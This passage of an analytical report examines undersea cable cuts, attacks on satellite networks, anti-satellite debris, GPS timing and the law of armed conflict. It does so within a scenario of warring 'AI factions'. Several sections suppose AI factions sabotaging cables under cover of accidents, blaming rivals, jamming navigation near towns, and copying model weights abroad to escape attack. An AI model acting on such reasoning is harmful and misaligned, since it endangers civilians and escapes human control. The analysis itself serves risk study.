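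A war could make the queue for repairs much longer. If 100 cables broke at once, each of the 22 ships would have four or five to repair, and the last repairs would finish after about 5 to 15 weeks. This assumes that the faults are spread evenly among the ships, that governments issue permits immediately and that nobody attacks the crews.

### Why some places lose more

| Incident | Cables damaged | Other routes | Time to repair | Effect on civilians |
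|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga, January 2022 | The only international cable | Satellite | Five weeks, and almost 18 months for full restoration | Nearly the whole country offline |
| Matsu islands, February 2023 | Both cables to Taiwan | Microwave radio | About seven weeks for the first cable | Very slow internet for about 14,000 people |
| West Africa, March 2024 | 4 | Newer cables and land routes | Several weeks | Outages in about a dozen countries |
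| Red Sea, February 2024 | 3 | Other cables and longer routes | Six months | Slower connections |
| Red Sea, September 2025 | 4 | Other cables and longer routes | Five months for three of them | Slower internet in the Middle East and South Asia |
| Baltic Sea, November 2024 | 2 | Many cables and land routes | Within two weeks | No interruption |

The number of damaged cables is a poor measure of the harm. Tonga lost almost all contact with the outside world when a volcanic eruption broke one cable, while the Baltic countries lost two without any interruption in service. Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* reports that the failure of a cable from Egypt also severely disrupted internet service across Syria, and that the state telephone company blamed sabotage.

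Two ships cut the undersea cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands, which lie close to the Chinese coast, within a week of each other. Taiwanese officials suspected a Chinese fishing boat and a cargo ship but did not prove that either crew had acted deliberately. A radio link kept essential services connected, but islanders could wait many minutes for a text message to go through.

Even several cables offer little protection if one event can break them all. In West Africa, an undersea landslide probably caused all four cable failures. Companies with space on Google's newer Equiano cable restored service sooner. In 2023, faults affected all five of Vietnam's international cables. Repairs took nine months, according to Nikolich and Gallo, who warn that simultaneous faults can use up a network's spare capacity.

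In 2024 a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, disabled a cargo ship in the Red Sea, and the ship dragged its anchor for two weeks before sinking. The anchor probably cut the three international cables, though the Houthis may not have been targeting them. Houthi attacks and trouble getting permits then delayed the repairs. The cause of the 2025 damage to Red Sea cables is unknown. News reports said two cables were damaged, but Mauldin, who studies cables for the research firm TeleGeography, counts four, one of which was still out of service in March 2026.

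Nobody seems to have estimated how many deaths any of these outages caused. A broken international cable does not stop water pumps or hospital ventilators, and domestic telephone calls may still work. But a hospital that keeps its records in another country could lose access to them, and a country whose power grid was also damaged would find it harder to order spare parts or ask for help.

### Accident or sabotage in the Baltic

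On December 25, 2024, the oil tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometers across the floor of the Gulf of Finland, damaging a power cable and four telecommunications cables. A Helsinki court dismissed the charges against three officers because it had no jurisdiction, according to The Moscow Times' *Finland Dismisses Case Over Baltic Cable Cuts* (2025). The court found that the device securing the anchor had failed. Prosecutors had accused the officers of neglecting their duties but never claimed that they meant to damage the cables, according to The Maritime Executive's *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage* (2025).

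The court also found that the damage had not affected Finland's energy supply or telecommunications seriously enough to meet the legal definition of the main offense. The damage to five cables therefore disrupted Finland less than damage to a single cable had disrupted Tonga.

However, the same court convicted the captain and boatswain of the cargo ship Fitburg, which damaged two telecommunications cables on December 31, 2025. The ship's anchor mechanism was working, and the crew had raised the anchor before leaving St. Petersburg, according to Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026). The anchor then dragged for about 130 kilometers, crossing seven other cables and a gas pipeline. The boatswain helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after Finnish authorities first contacted it, according to PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain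 and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage*.

In November 2026 the court convicted the captain and boatswain of aggravated sabotage, concluding that they must have known the anchor was down. Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain intends to appeal. The verdict does not establish that the Russian government ordered the damage. In May 2026 the International Cable Protection Committee said it believed there had been no verified case of state sabotage of a cable since the Second World War, though it keeps no data on the question.

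Some governments are evidently preparing for such attacks. Western officials told Reuters that Russian submersibles had practiced using a new weapon against cables near the Arctic islands of Svalbard in spring 2026, until British, Norwegian and American forces confronted them. The weapon would leave little evidence of who used it, according to MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026). The officials were anonymous, so their description of the weapon is hard to check.

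Cable accidents are so common that an attacker can hope people will mistake sabotage for one. For an AI faction, this would make a cable safer to attack than a power station, at least before open fighting began. A faction might also blame its rival for a real accident and retaliate.

### Attacks on satellite networks

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the network. The satellite was undamaged, but customers across Europe lost their connections, and Viasat shipped about 30,000 replacement modems. Western governments blamed Russia for the attack.

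The German company Enercon lost remote control of about 5,800 wind turbines totaling around 11 gigawatts of capacity. The turbines kept generating electricity automatically, so nobody lost power. But Enercon could not monitor them or reset them remotely if they developed faults, and reconnecting about 95 percent of them took nearly two months. An attack on a Ukrainian military supplier had disrupted energy companies in a country that was not at war. If the grid had been failing at the same time, operators might have needed the remote controls to balance supply and demand.

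Ukraine's soldiers, civilians and officials rely heavily on Starlink. Poland bought 24,560 terminals for Ukraine between 2022 and 2024, according to Trud's *Разузнаването на НАТО обвинява Русия в разработване на оръжия срещу мрежата Starlink*. The Ukrainian military fits Starlink receivers to many of its drones. After Russia attacked Kyiv's data centers in September 2026, the blogger Serhii Sternenko advised residents to get terminals before winter, according to the Hungarian news site 444. Terminals work when local cables fail but still need electricity.

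Starlink's ground equipment outside Ukraine has become a target because Ukraine's military uses the network. On September 23, 2026, a fire damaged the power supply and generator of a Starlink ground station in Poland, but the station kept working. It and a station in Lithuania serve a large part of Central and Eastern Europe, according to Mediasat's *Fire hits Starlink ground station in Poland that serves Ukraine* (2026). Poland's digital affairs minister warned that an outage at the Polish station could affect cash machines as well as the Ukrainian army.

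In October, two masked people set fire to 11 of 17 Starlink antennas at a site in Bulgaria, according to The Insider's *Lithuania reports attempted arson attack on Starlink equipment*. An attempted arson of Starlink equipment in Vilnius followed on October 18. Lithuanian security services had warned the company beforehand, and the fire caused only minor damage. Police suspect one sabotage group of both attacks and a third in another country, and Lithuanian authorities believe the group worked for Russia, according to UA.News' *Lithuanian police link Starlink arson attempts in three countries*. Moscow calls such accusations baseless, according to The Straits Times' *Lithuania says attempted Starlink arson was Russia-linked sabotage*.

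The fires did little to interrupt service, whereas the attack on Viasat's modems disconnected customers in many countries within hours. A network with many ground stations can lose one and send its traffic through others, but all its users may depend on the same software. Starlink had a worldwide outage of about two and a half hours in July 2025, which SpaceX blamed on an internal software failure. An AI faction skilled at hacking might therefore cut off far more people by attacking a satellite company's computers than by attacking its antennas.

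### Iran's threat to Gulf cables

In October 2026, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that data centers in the Gulf and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if Iran's war with the United States resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Yadollah Javani of the Revolutionary Guards later said Iran could target seven major cables under the Strait of Hormuz. Two anonymous security officials told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to hit undersea cables in the Gulf, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*. One added that Iran would try to prevent repairs.

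The worldwide effect would probably be small because less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through the strait. The Red Sea matters more because its cables provide over 90 percent of the capacity between Europe and Asia, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*. Iran has not publicly threatened those cables, though its Houthi allies could reach them.

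Sources disagree about how badly the Gulf countries would suffer. UA.News' *Windward tracked Iran-linked tankers near subsea cables* says that Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on cables through Hormuz. Mauldin's more detailed account contradicts this for three of the four, since Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar all have land connections to Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait also has one to Iraq. He warns that these routes might not have the capacity to carry all the sea cables' traffic, so the likely result is slow and unreliable service rather than complete isolation.

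Repairs would be difficult even if Iran did not attack the ships. In March, only one of the five ships belonging to the region's main repair company was inside the Gulf. In May, after Iran said it would charge fees for cables, the French company Alcatel Submarine Networks paused its repairs in the region, according to the ship-tracking company Windward. The National (2026) reported Windward's claim but got no response from Alcatel.

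Windward also found that three tankers under American sanctions and an Iranian fishing vessel had slowed down or circled near cable routes in October. Some switched off their tracking signals. Windward thought the crews might have been mapping the cables or placing explosives. No attack or explosives had been confirmed when Sada El-Balad's *رصد 4 سفن إيرانية بالقرب من كابلات الاتصالات في خليج عُمان* reported the movements, and slowing down or switching off a tracking signal does not prove sabotage.

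Iran may benefit from the threat even if it never cuts a cable. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute told Reuters that Iran wanted Gulf governments and company executives to press President Trump not to attack again. Companies are already responding. Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million by 2030 on cables and land routes in the Middle East, which would also give the public more ways to stay connected.

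### What an AI faction would lose

A faction that trains a model at one site would lose little if the intercontinental cables failed. Most training traffic passes between chips in the same building or campus, and the site can store its training data in advance. Cutting its cables would gain the attacker almost no capacity-days, the measure used earlier to compare targets, because the machines would keep running.

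Training one model across several distant sites needs much more communication. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, or weights, and each takes up two bytes. If each site sends a full set of updates every ten seconds, then

traffic = 2 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second

Losing a large cable could stop this kind of training. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs about 500 times less communication, which would reduce the traffic in this example to 3.2 gigabits per second. They tested it on small models, so it may not work as well on the largest ones.

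Answering text questions takes little bandwidth. A million 4,000-byte answers a second would take 32 gigabits per second, less than a thousandth of what the 2Africa cable can carry. Video would need far more. A faction that earned money from distant customers could therefore keep serving many of them over a few surviving cables if its traffic got priority. Ordinary users might then lose their connections.

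The attack would matter more if the faction needed to escape. Copying the 1-trillion-parameter model to another continent takes less than three minutes at 100 gigabits per second, but about nine days over a satellite terminal that uploads 20 megabits per second. An attacker could cut a rival's cables just before striking its data centers, to stop it from moving the model to safety. This would fail if the rival had already stored copies elsewhere, which costs much less than keeping spare chips to run them.

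Cutting a cable can also harm the faction that does it. One cable carries traffic for many companies and countries, so breaking it cuts off everyone who relies on it. A faction with machines on several continents might damage its own operations as much as its rival's. A faction that works within one region or has other routes would have less reason to hold back, much as a faction with on-site generation is more willing to attack a shared grid.

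Keeping some cables intact can also help an attacker gather intelligence. In 1914 Britain cut Germany's undersea cables, which forced German messages onto networks that Britain controlled. An AI faction might similarly cut only the routes it could not monitor. People using the surviving cables would stay connected, but with less capacity and perhaps less privacy.

Cutting communications could also make a war harder to end. If a faction consists of many copies of an AI system in different places, some might not hear that the others had agreed to stop fighting. They could continue to attack power stations or data centers under old instructions, and the rival might conclude that the agreement was false. Two factions that wanted to keep a settlement possible would have a reason to leave at least one reliable link between them.

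## Physics and simulation: anti-satellite weapons, debris and satellite timing

The hackers who cut off Viasat's customers in 2022 left the satellite working. Smashing a satellite has longer-lasting effects, because its fragments stay in orbit and can destroy other satellites. Debris is a serious danger to satellites in low orbits, but it is one of the less likely ways to lose GPS, despite a common fear that collisions would multiply until nobody could use it. GPS signals guide ambulances and ships and supply the satellite timing that telephone, power and payment networks rely on.

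### How a satellite becomes thousands of fragments

The United States, Russia, China and India have all created debris by testing anti-satellite weapons. In the most direct kind of test, a rocket carries a guided projectile into a satellite's path. China destroyed an old weather satellite this way on January 11, 2007. *2007 Chinese Anti-Satellite Test Fact Sheet* (Weeden, 2012) gives the collision speed as more than 32,400 kilometers per hour. At that speed, each kilogram of the projectile carries about ten times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT releases, so the projectile needs no explosive.

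Weeden explains that solid objects behave like liquids in such an impact, so the projectile and the satellite in effect passed through each other. The satellite's fragments kept roughly its direction and speed. But small differences in speed change how long a fragment takes to circle the Earth, so within minutes the cloud began to spread along the satellite's old orbit.

Published debris counts include only the larger fragments. The American tracking network has historically followed objects of about 10 centimeters or more in low Earth orbit, the region below 2,000 kilometers. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025) warns that pieces too small to track are also a major risk to satellites.

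### Why height decides how long debris lasts

Very thin air extends far above the Earth and slows whatever moves through it, so fragments in low orbits gradually sink and burn up. Russia destroyed a dead military satellite at about 470 kilometers on November 15, 2021. China hit its satellite at 865 kilometers, where the air is roughly a hundred times thinner.

| | Chinese test, 2007 | Russian test, 2021 |
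|---|---|---|
| Height | 865 km | About 470 km |
| Tracked fragments | 3,536 | Over 1,800 |
| Fragments still in orbit | At most 2,652 after nearly 20 years | 661 after nine months, about 67 after 27 months |

The totals come from *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* and *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing*, two 2024 fact sheets by the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organization. SpaceNews reported the nine-month count for the Russian test. The number of fragments from that test halved about every six months.

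The Chinese fragments are falling much more slowly, though faster than in one early forecast. *Chinese ASAT Test*, on the satellite-tracking website CelesTrak, predicted that 79 percent would still be in orbit after 100 years. By October 2026, only 2,652 tracked fragments remained from all countries' tests combined, according to Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite and Debris Population* (2026). Even if all of them came from the Chinese test, a quarter of its fragments have already fallen out of orbit. The forecast covered only the 2,150 pieces known at the time, and trackers may have later found lighter ones, which fall sooner.

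*Characterization of the Catalog Fengyun-1C Fragments and Their Long-term Effect*, a NASA study, called the altitude of the Chinese test probably the worst in low Earth orbit for a major breakup, because so many satellites and fragments were already there. Two years later, a working American satellite and a dead Russian one collided by accident at 790 kilometers. NASA found that the test and the collision together more than doubled the number of tracked objects below 1,000 kilometers.

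### When collisions outpace decay

A debris cascade, also called Kessler syndrome, begins when the average fragment leads to more than one new fragment before it falls. It works much like an epidemic:

new fragments per fragment = yearly chance of hitting a satellite × years in orbit × fragments per collision

Suppose each collision makes 3,000 fragments large enough to break up another satellite. If each fragment stays in orbit for 50 years, a cascade can sustain itself when a fragment's yearly chance of hitting a satellite is above 1 in 150,000. If each fragment falls after six months, that chance has to be above 1 in 1,500. The chance rises with the number of satellites, so companies can push an orbit over the threshold just by launching more of them.

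Some orbits have probably already passed the point where debris keeps increasing without new launches. According to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), debris would increase even if all launches stopped, because breakups add fragments faster than old ones fall out of orbit. Simulations cited in *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) put the unstable region above 600 to 800 kilometers. A newer assessment extends that region to include the main group of Starlink satellites, at about 550 kilometers.

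Most such models calculate average behavior. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity (2026)* instead treats each collision as a random event, and finds that chance alone can start a cascade. A few collisions close together could add enough fragments to sustain a cascade, even in an orbit that would be stable on average. An attacker that destroyed several satellites would have a similar effect.

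Thiele and colleagues say that a debris cascade takes decades to centuries to develop, so a faction trying to win a war within months would gain nothing from starting one.

### The first collision could come within days

Satellite operators prevent most collisions by steering satellites out of the way. Thiele and colleagues estimated how long it would take for a possible collision to occur if all steering stopped, a measure they call the CRASH Clock. It fell from 164 days in January 2018 to 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026, mainly because companies had launched so many satellites. By October 2026, Starlink had 11,148 of the 17,098 active satellites in orbit.

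Thiele and colleagues divided low Earth orbit into shells one kilometer thick and treated the objects in each like molecules of a gas. For satellites of one type,

collisions per second = ½ × (satellites per cubic kilometer)² × collision area × relative speed × volume of the shell

Doubling the number of satellites in a shell therefore quadruples the collision rate. At 550 kilometers, the typical relative speed is about 10 kilometers per second. Thiele and colleagues also simulated the objects' actual orbits, and the rates of close approaches agreed with the formula to within a factor of two.

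The clock includes some near misses because it counts two satellites passing within 10 meters as a possible collision, as their long solar panels might touch. With a limit of 4.8 meters between satellites, and half that between a satellite and a piece of debris, the value for June 2025 is 23 days instead of 5.5. The clock also leaves out objects too small to track, according to the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock*, which has the opposite effect on the value. The trend is more reliable than any single value, since the values under both sets of limits fell about thirtyfold between 2018 and 2025.

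The chance of at least one possible collision within a given time is

1 − e^(−days without steering ÷ CRASH Clock)

At the May 2026 value, the chance of a possible collision is 33 percent if satellites cannot steer for one day and 94 percent if they cannot steer for a week. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance maneuvers between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes. An AI faction might stop satellites from steering without firing a missile, by disabling the computers that operators use to track and control them. But a short interruption would probably be harmless. If Starlink's two-and-a-half-hour outage in July 2025 had stopped every satellite in low orbit from steering, the chance of a possible collision would have been about 2 percent.

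Satellites could keep working after a major collision, though at greater risk. Thiele and colleagues compare such a collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill rather than an immediate end to space operations. They also stress that the clock does not measure the time until a cascade begins.

### Why GPS would probably survive a cascade

GPS satellites orbit at an altitude of about 20,200 kilometers. Fragments from the accidental collision of 2009 spread across altitudes from 200 to 1,700 kilometers, according to *Space Sustainability (2026)*. To reach GPS satellites from the altitude of the Chinese test, a fragment would need about a quarter more speed than it had in its original orbit. Few fragments gain that much, and any that did would spend only part of each orbit near GPS satellites. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that just over 83 percent of tracked debris is in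 low Earth orbit.

A cascade could affect GPS indirectly by making it harder to launch replacements. *Space Sustainability* warns that debris might make access to orbit dangerous or even impossible, though "impossible" is probably too strong for GPS. An orbit could become too dangerous for satellites to operate in but still be safe enough for rockets to cross, because a rocket can pass through the crowded altitudes in less than an hour, while a satellite operating there for five years faces the same danger for about 44,000 hours.

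A launch stoppage would also take years to affect GPS. About 30 GPS satellites are in service, 24 are enough to cover the world, and most last more than ten years. A cascade of debris collisions would do far more harm to the satellites in low orbits that provide internet access, photograph the ground and help forecast the weather.

### More likely ways to lose the signal

| Route | Reach | Duration | Evidence so far |
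|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming or false signals | A city, region or stretch of sea | As long as the transmitter works | Widespread in current wars |
| Cyberattack on the control system | Possibly all GPS satellites | Until operators regain control | No publicly known shutdown of GPS |
| Loss of ground stations | All GPS satellites | Accuracy declines gradually until repairs | No known wartime case |
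| Direct attack on satellites | One satellite per missile, perhaps many for a nuclear weapon | Years | Missile tests, but no known hit at this height |
| Blocked replacement launches | All GPS satellites | Years before service suffers | No known case |

GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. Spoofing, or sending false signals, can make a receiver report the wrong place or time. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) says that Russia, Iran and others use both methods at scale. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) says that in active wars, countries have used only methods that leave satellites intact. An AI faction would have similar reasons to prefer such methods, since jammers are inexpensive and the attacker can stop jamming at any time.

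Whether missiles can destroy GPS satellites is much less certain. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) says China may already have a basic weapon for higher orbits, because one of its rockets reached 30,000 kilometers in 2013. Secure World Foundation considers China's high-altitude weapon experimental and finds no public evidence that Russia is developing missiles to reach satellites above low Earth orbit. The U.S. Space Force also says Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which could threaten every kind of satellite.

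Destroying a GPS satellite would leave debris in its orbit almost permanently, because there is practically no air at that height to slow the debris down. Europe, Russia and China have their own navigation satellites, and many receivers can use several systems, so losing GPS alone would not leave everyone without a signal. But the systems broadcast on similar frequencies, so one jammer can block them all.

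### What satellite timing does

GPS satellites carry atomic clocks, which ground stations regularly correct. A receiver uses the satellites' signals to work out the time as well as its position. A telephone mast can therefore keep time to within a millionth of a second without an expensive clock of its own.

Many neighboring phone masts share a frequency and alternate between sending and receiving. If their clocks disagree by more than about 1.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), their signals start to interfere. Operators could switch off some masts or reduce their capacity, so callers would probably have slower and less reliable service before losing it completely.

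**Power grids.** Sensors at distant substations use satellite timing to measure the electrical wave at the same instant, which helps operators locate faults and notice disturbances early. Generators stay in step through the grid itself, so losing satellite timing should not cause a blackout. Losing it would be a greater problem on a grid that an attack had already damaged.

A card payment can tolerate a clock error of a second or more, but it needs a working telephone or data network. Stock trading needs more accurate clocks. European rules require the fastest traders to record times to within 100 microseconds, and an exchange that lost accurate time might have to suspend trading.

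**Data centers.** Some databases with copies in several places use clock time to order transactions. They can often tolerate errors of milliseconds. AI training depends even less on precise time, because chips working on the same model stay in step by exchanging results and waiting for one another.

### How long local clocks can take over

Holdover is the period for which a local clock can replace the satellite signal. If the clock runs slightly fast or slow at a steady rate, then

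holdover = largest acceptable error ÷ error per second

A clock that gains one second in every 10 billion would be off by 1.5 microseconds after 15,000 seconds, or about four hours. The table shows the error for clocks that drift by one part in 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion, which are round numbers for a good quartz clock, a rubidium atomic clock and a cesium atomic clock.

| Use | Acceptable error | Quartz | Rubidium | Cesium |
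|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone masts sharing a frequency | 1.5 microseconds | 4 hours | 2 days | 17 days |
| Power grid sensors | 26 microseconds | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| Fastest share trading | 100 microseconds | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |

Age and temperature change a real clock's rate, so the longest times in the table are too optimistic. Cheap quartz clocks would do much worse than the table indicates. But a few good atomic clocks can serve a whole country if fiber-optic lines distribute their time. A short jamming attack should therefore do little harm to networks with good clocks, but an outage of several weeks could disrupt telephone service even where operators had prepared for it.

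Companies may not buy enough backup timing on their own to prevent wider economic damage. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination*, a British study, found signs that the direct financial benefit to them is too small. A telephone company, for instance, loses some revenue when its network fails, but it does not pay for the harm caused when an ambulance arrives late.

### Estimates of the cost

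The main American estimate of the cost of losing GPS comes from O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019), in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, which RTI International, a research institute, produced for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They combined the judgment of nearly 200 experts with surveys and economic models. A 30-day outage would cost about $1 billion a day, or less than 2 percent of American output at the time, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS*. The cost would be 50 percent higher in April and May, when farmers use GPS for planting, according to ExecutiveGov (2019). Trajectory Magazine's *A Vulnerable GPS* puts the 30-day total at about $35 billion.

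The consultancy London Economics (2023) estimated that an outage of all satellite navigation systems would cost Britain £1.42 billion if it lasted one day and £7.64 billion if it lasted seven, according to a UK government summary (2023). Emergency services, shipping and road transport account for 87.6 percent of the seven-day loss.

The British figure is about £16 per person per day, or roughly $20, while the American one is about $3. Much of the difference must come from the methods, because British people are unlikely to depend on satellite navigation nearly seven times as much as Americans. For example, the American estimate covers a longer outage, which gives people more time to adapt.

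London Economics also valued the benefits of satellite navigation to Britain at £13.62 billion a year, so losing it for one week would cost more than half of a year's benefits. A sudden outage can cost this much because dispatchers and shipping companies have reorganized their work around the signal and may no longer have the maps, staff or skills they used before.

Neither estimate describes a war over compute. An earlier study, London Economics' *Economic impact to the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2017), treated the outage as a stand-alone event and warned that its estimates might be too optimistic. In a war, the power might fail as well. Some losses would overlap, since a truck without fuel can't make deliveries even if its navigation works. Others would get worse, because repair crews would have more damaged equipment to find and ambulances would have more patients to reach. The estimates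 are also in money, so they don't show how many people would die.

### What jamming has shown so far

Jamming has caused less disruption than these estimates might suggest. London Economics' *Flying blind* (2024) examined satellite navigation failures at two major American airports. Delays, diversions and cancellations were close to the annual average at both, with no significant change from the week before. However, aviation is unusually well prepared because pilots and controllers have radar, radio beacons and established procedures, while an ambulance driver with only a phone for directions has fewer alternatives.

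Russian jamming has affected GPS across Europe, and the ITU has called it "extremely worrisome and unacceptable", according to the U.S. Space Force. The jamming has not caused a general failure of Europe's telephone networks or power grids, but this is only weak evidence that they would keep working in a complete GPS outage. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block much of a jammer's signal at ground level, so aircraft often lose GPS while telephone masts below them still receive it.

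### Who would lose most

A rival faction would lose few capacity-days of computing in an attack on satellite timing. Its data centers could keep training models, communicate over ground fiber and use their own atomic clocks. A cesium clock costs tens of thousands of dollars, which is trivial for a data center worth billions. Most of the harm would fall on people who need ambulances, ships and telephones, and on farmers during planting.

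A faction that depended on drones, satellite links or images from space would have more to lose. Its rival might jam signals around a battlefield or interfere with particular satellites. A faction that hoped to use low orbits later would have little reason to fill them with debris, just as it might spare a power grid it expected to need. A losing faction might not care about debris, especially if it had few satellites of its own.

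Defensive jamming might disrupt satellite timing more often than attacks on satellites do. Drones struck data centers repeatedly in 2026, and many drones use satellite navigation. A faction could protect its data centers by jamming satellite navigation signals around them continuously throughout a war. If a data center were near a town, the jamming could also disrupt navigation for ambulances and timing for cell towers, even though every satellite still worked.

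## Legal texts: when shared infrastructure may be attacked

The governments that bombed power grids and data centers had legal duties towards the civilians who used them. Under the law of armed conflict, a power station that serves a city can be a lawful target if it also helps the enemy's armed forces, but the attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians.

### The two-part test

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, allows armed forces to attack only military objectives. To be a military objective, an object must meet both of these conditions:

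1. It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Every other object is civilian. The law has no third category for dual-use objects, so one that meets both conditions is a military objective.

The legal scholar Michael Schmitt explains the test in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026). A military aircraft contributes to military action by its nature, and a bridge may do so by its location. In Schmitt's view, power stations and warehouses have no military nature, so they usually become military objectives through their present use or their purpose (intended future use). A power station that stops supplying a base becomes a civilian object again unless the attacker has good reason to expect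 it to resume.

An attacker needs reliable evidence of a military purpose. In July 2026, Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries and killed eight employees. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for drones. Schmitt writes that regular deliveries to military manufacturers would meet the first condition, but that a stock of electronics they might someday buy would not. By the same reasoning, chips that could run military AI do not make a data center a military objective unless the armed forces use them or plan to.

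The share of civilian use makes no difference at this stage. A power station that supplies a military command post contributes to military action even if nearly all its output goes to homes. But the attacker must assess each object separately, so one substation that feeds an air base does not make the whole grid a target.

The advantage must also be military. Griffith identified four reasons for attacking electricity. Hampering military operations counts, and slowing weapons production can count if the power station supplies arms factories. Lowering civilian morale and putting pressure on leaders do not. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal for claims from the 1998 to 2000 war, took a broader view, reasoning that few military advantages were more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". Schmitt objects that this removes the word "military" from the test.

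### Doubt, proportionality and precautions

Under the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether an object is a military objective must treat it as civilian. Since commanders are rarely certain, lawyers disagree about how much doubt should rule out an attack. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says the answer depends on the value of the attack, its chance of success, the degree of uncertainty and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong.

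Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks. According to Crimes of War's *Protection of the civilian population*, these include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective and attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A computer virus aimed at a rival's data center could fall under this ban if it was likely to spread uncontrollably to hospitals.

Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, but does not set how many deaths a given advantage can justify. The test is the harm the attacker could expect beforehand, which may differ from the actual result.

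An attacker must also take all feasible precautions. These include checking what the target is, choosing a weapon and time of day that endanger fewer people, and considering other targets that would give the same advantage. For example, if an attacker could stop a data center by disabling the data center's own power plant, it would have to consider that option before destroying a substation that also served a town.

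### Water, dams and nuclear plants

Article 54 gives extra protection to objects that civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock and drinking water installations. An attacker may not destroy them to deprive civilians of food or water. The rule exempts objects that only enemy forces use and objects that directly support military action. But when attacking objects of the second kind, the attacker may not leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move. Schmitt considers this rule especially relevant to Iran's 2026 attacks on desalination plants in Kuwait, which gets roughly 90 percent of its drinking water from desalination.

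Article 54 does not mention electricity in its list of examples, but the list is not exhaustive. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) argues that an attack on a data center might also violate the article, because cities now use software to manage water and other essentials. The argument would be most convincing if the data center's failure would stop the water supply and the waterworks could not operate its pumps by hand.

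Article 56 prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The exceptions are very narrow. The article does not cover nuclear research or enrichment sites.

The Protocol had 175 parties in June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Russia and Ukraine are among them. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. All three must still follow customary law, which is general practice that states accept as law.

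| Rule | States in the treaty | States outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part test, proportionality and precautions | Bound by the treaty | Bound by customary law |
| Objects needed for survival | Bound by Article 54 | Starvation of civilians banned, but the United States disputes some details of Article 54 |
| Dams and nuclear power stations | Bound by Article 56 | Must take "particular care" |
| Reprisals against civilian objects | Banned | Disputed, and lawful at most under strict conditions |

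A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. In July 2026 President Trump threatened to destroy an Iranian bridge or power plant each time Iran fired on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Schmitt concluded that such attacks would be unlawful unless each bridge or plant was a military objective. The United States could not justify them as reprisals because, among other reasons, it was not the victim of the Iranian attacks.

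### A data center with military and civilian customers

Amazon has a contract to provide cloud computing to the US military, but that does not make all its buildings military objectives. A data center qualifies only if it serves the armed forces or is expected to. According to Just Security, storing intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI would be an effective contribution, but storing personnel files for park rangers would not.

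A data center is a military objective only if it is running, updating or otherwise supporting military systems, or is about to do so. Having trained a model before the war is not enough, even if soldiers now use that model. This requirement limits attacks on AI companies' training sites, though an attacker could still argue that a site was training the next version of a military system.

According to Just Security's analysis, backup copies elsewhere reduce the advantage of an attack but do not eliminate it. The smaller advantage then counts in the proportionality assessment. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), also says that backups should not affect whether an attack offers a definite military advantage.

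Suppose a tenth of the servers in one building do military work and the rest serve hospitals and shops. Under the prevailing interpretation, the whole building is a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker must count the loss of the other servers as civilian harm.

The United States and Israel hold that a building which is a military objective has no separate civilian parts, at least if an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. The loss of civilian servers in such a building would then not count in the proportionality assessment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, holds that the attacker must count damage to servers it can identify as purely civilian, and must consider a more precise method, such as hacking the military servers. Under both views, the attacker must count harm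 to people inside the building and damage to civilian buildings nearby.

Schmitt supports a third, minority position, under which an attacker that can identify and strike only the part of a building in military use may not attack the rest, which remains a civilian object. This would seldom protect civilian servers from a bomb, because fire and water can destroy a whole hall, but it could protect them from a cyberattack.

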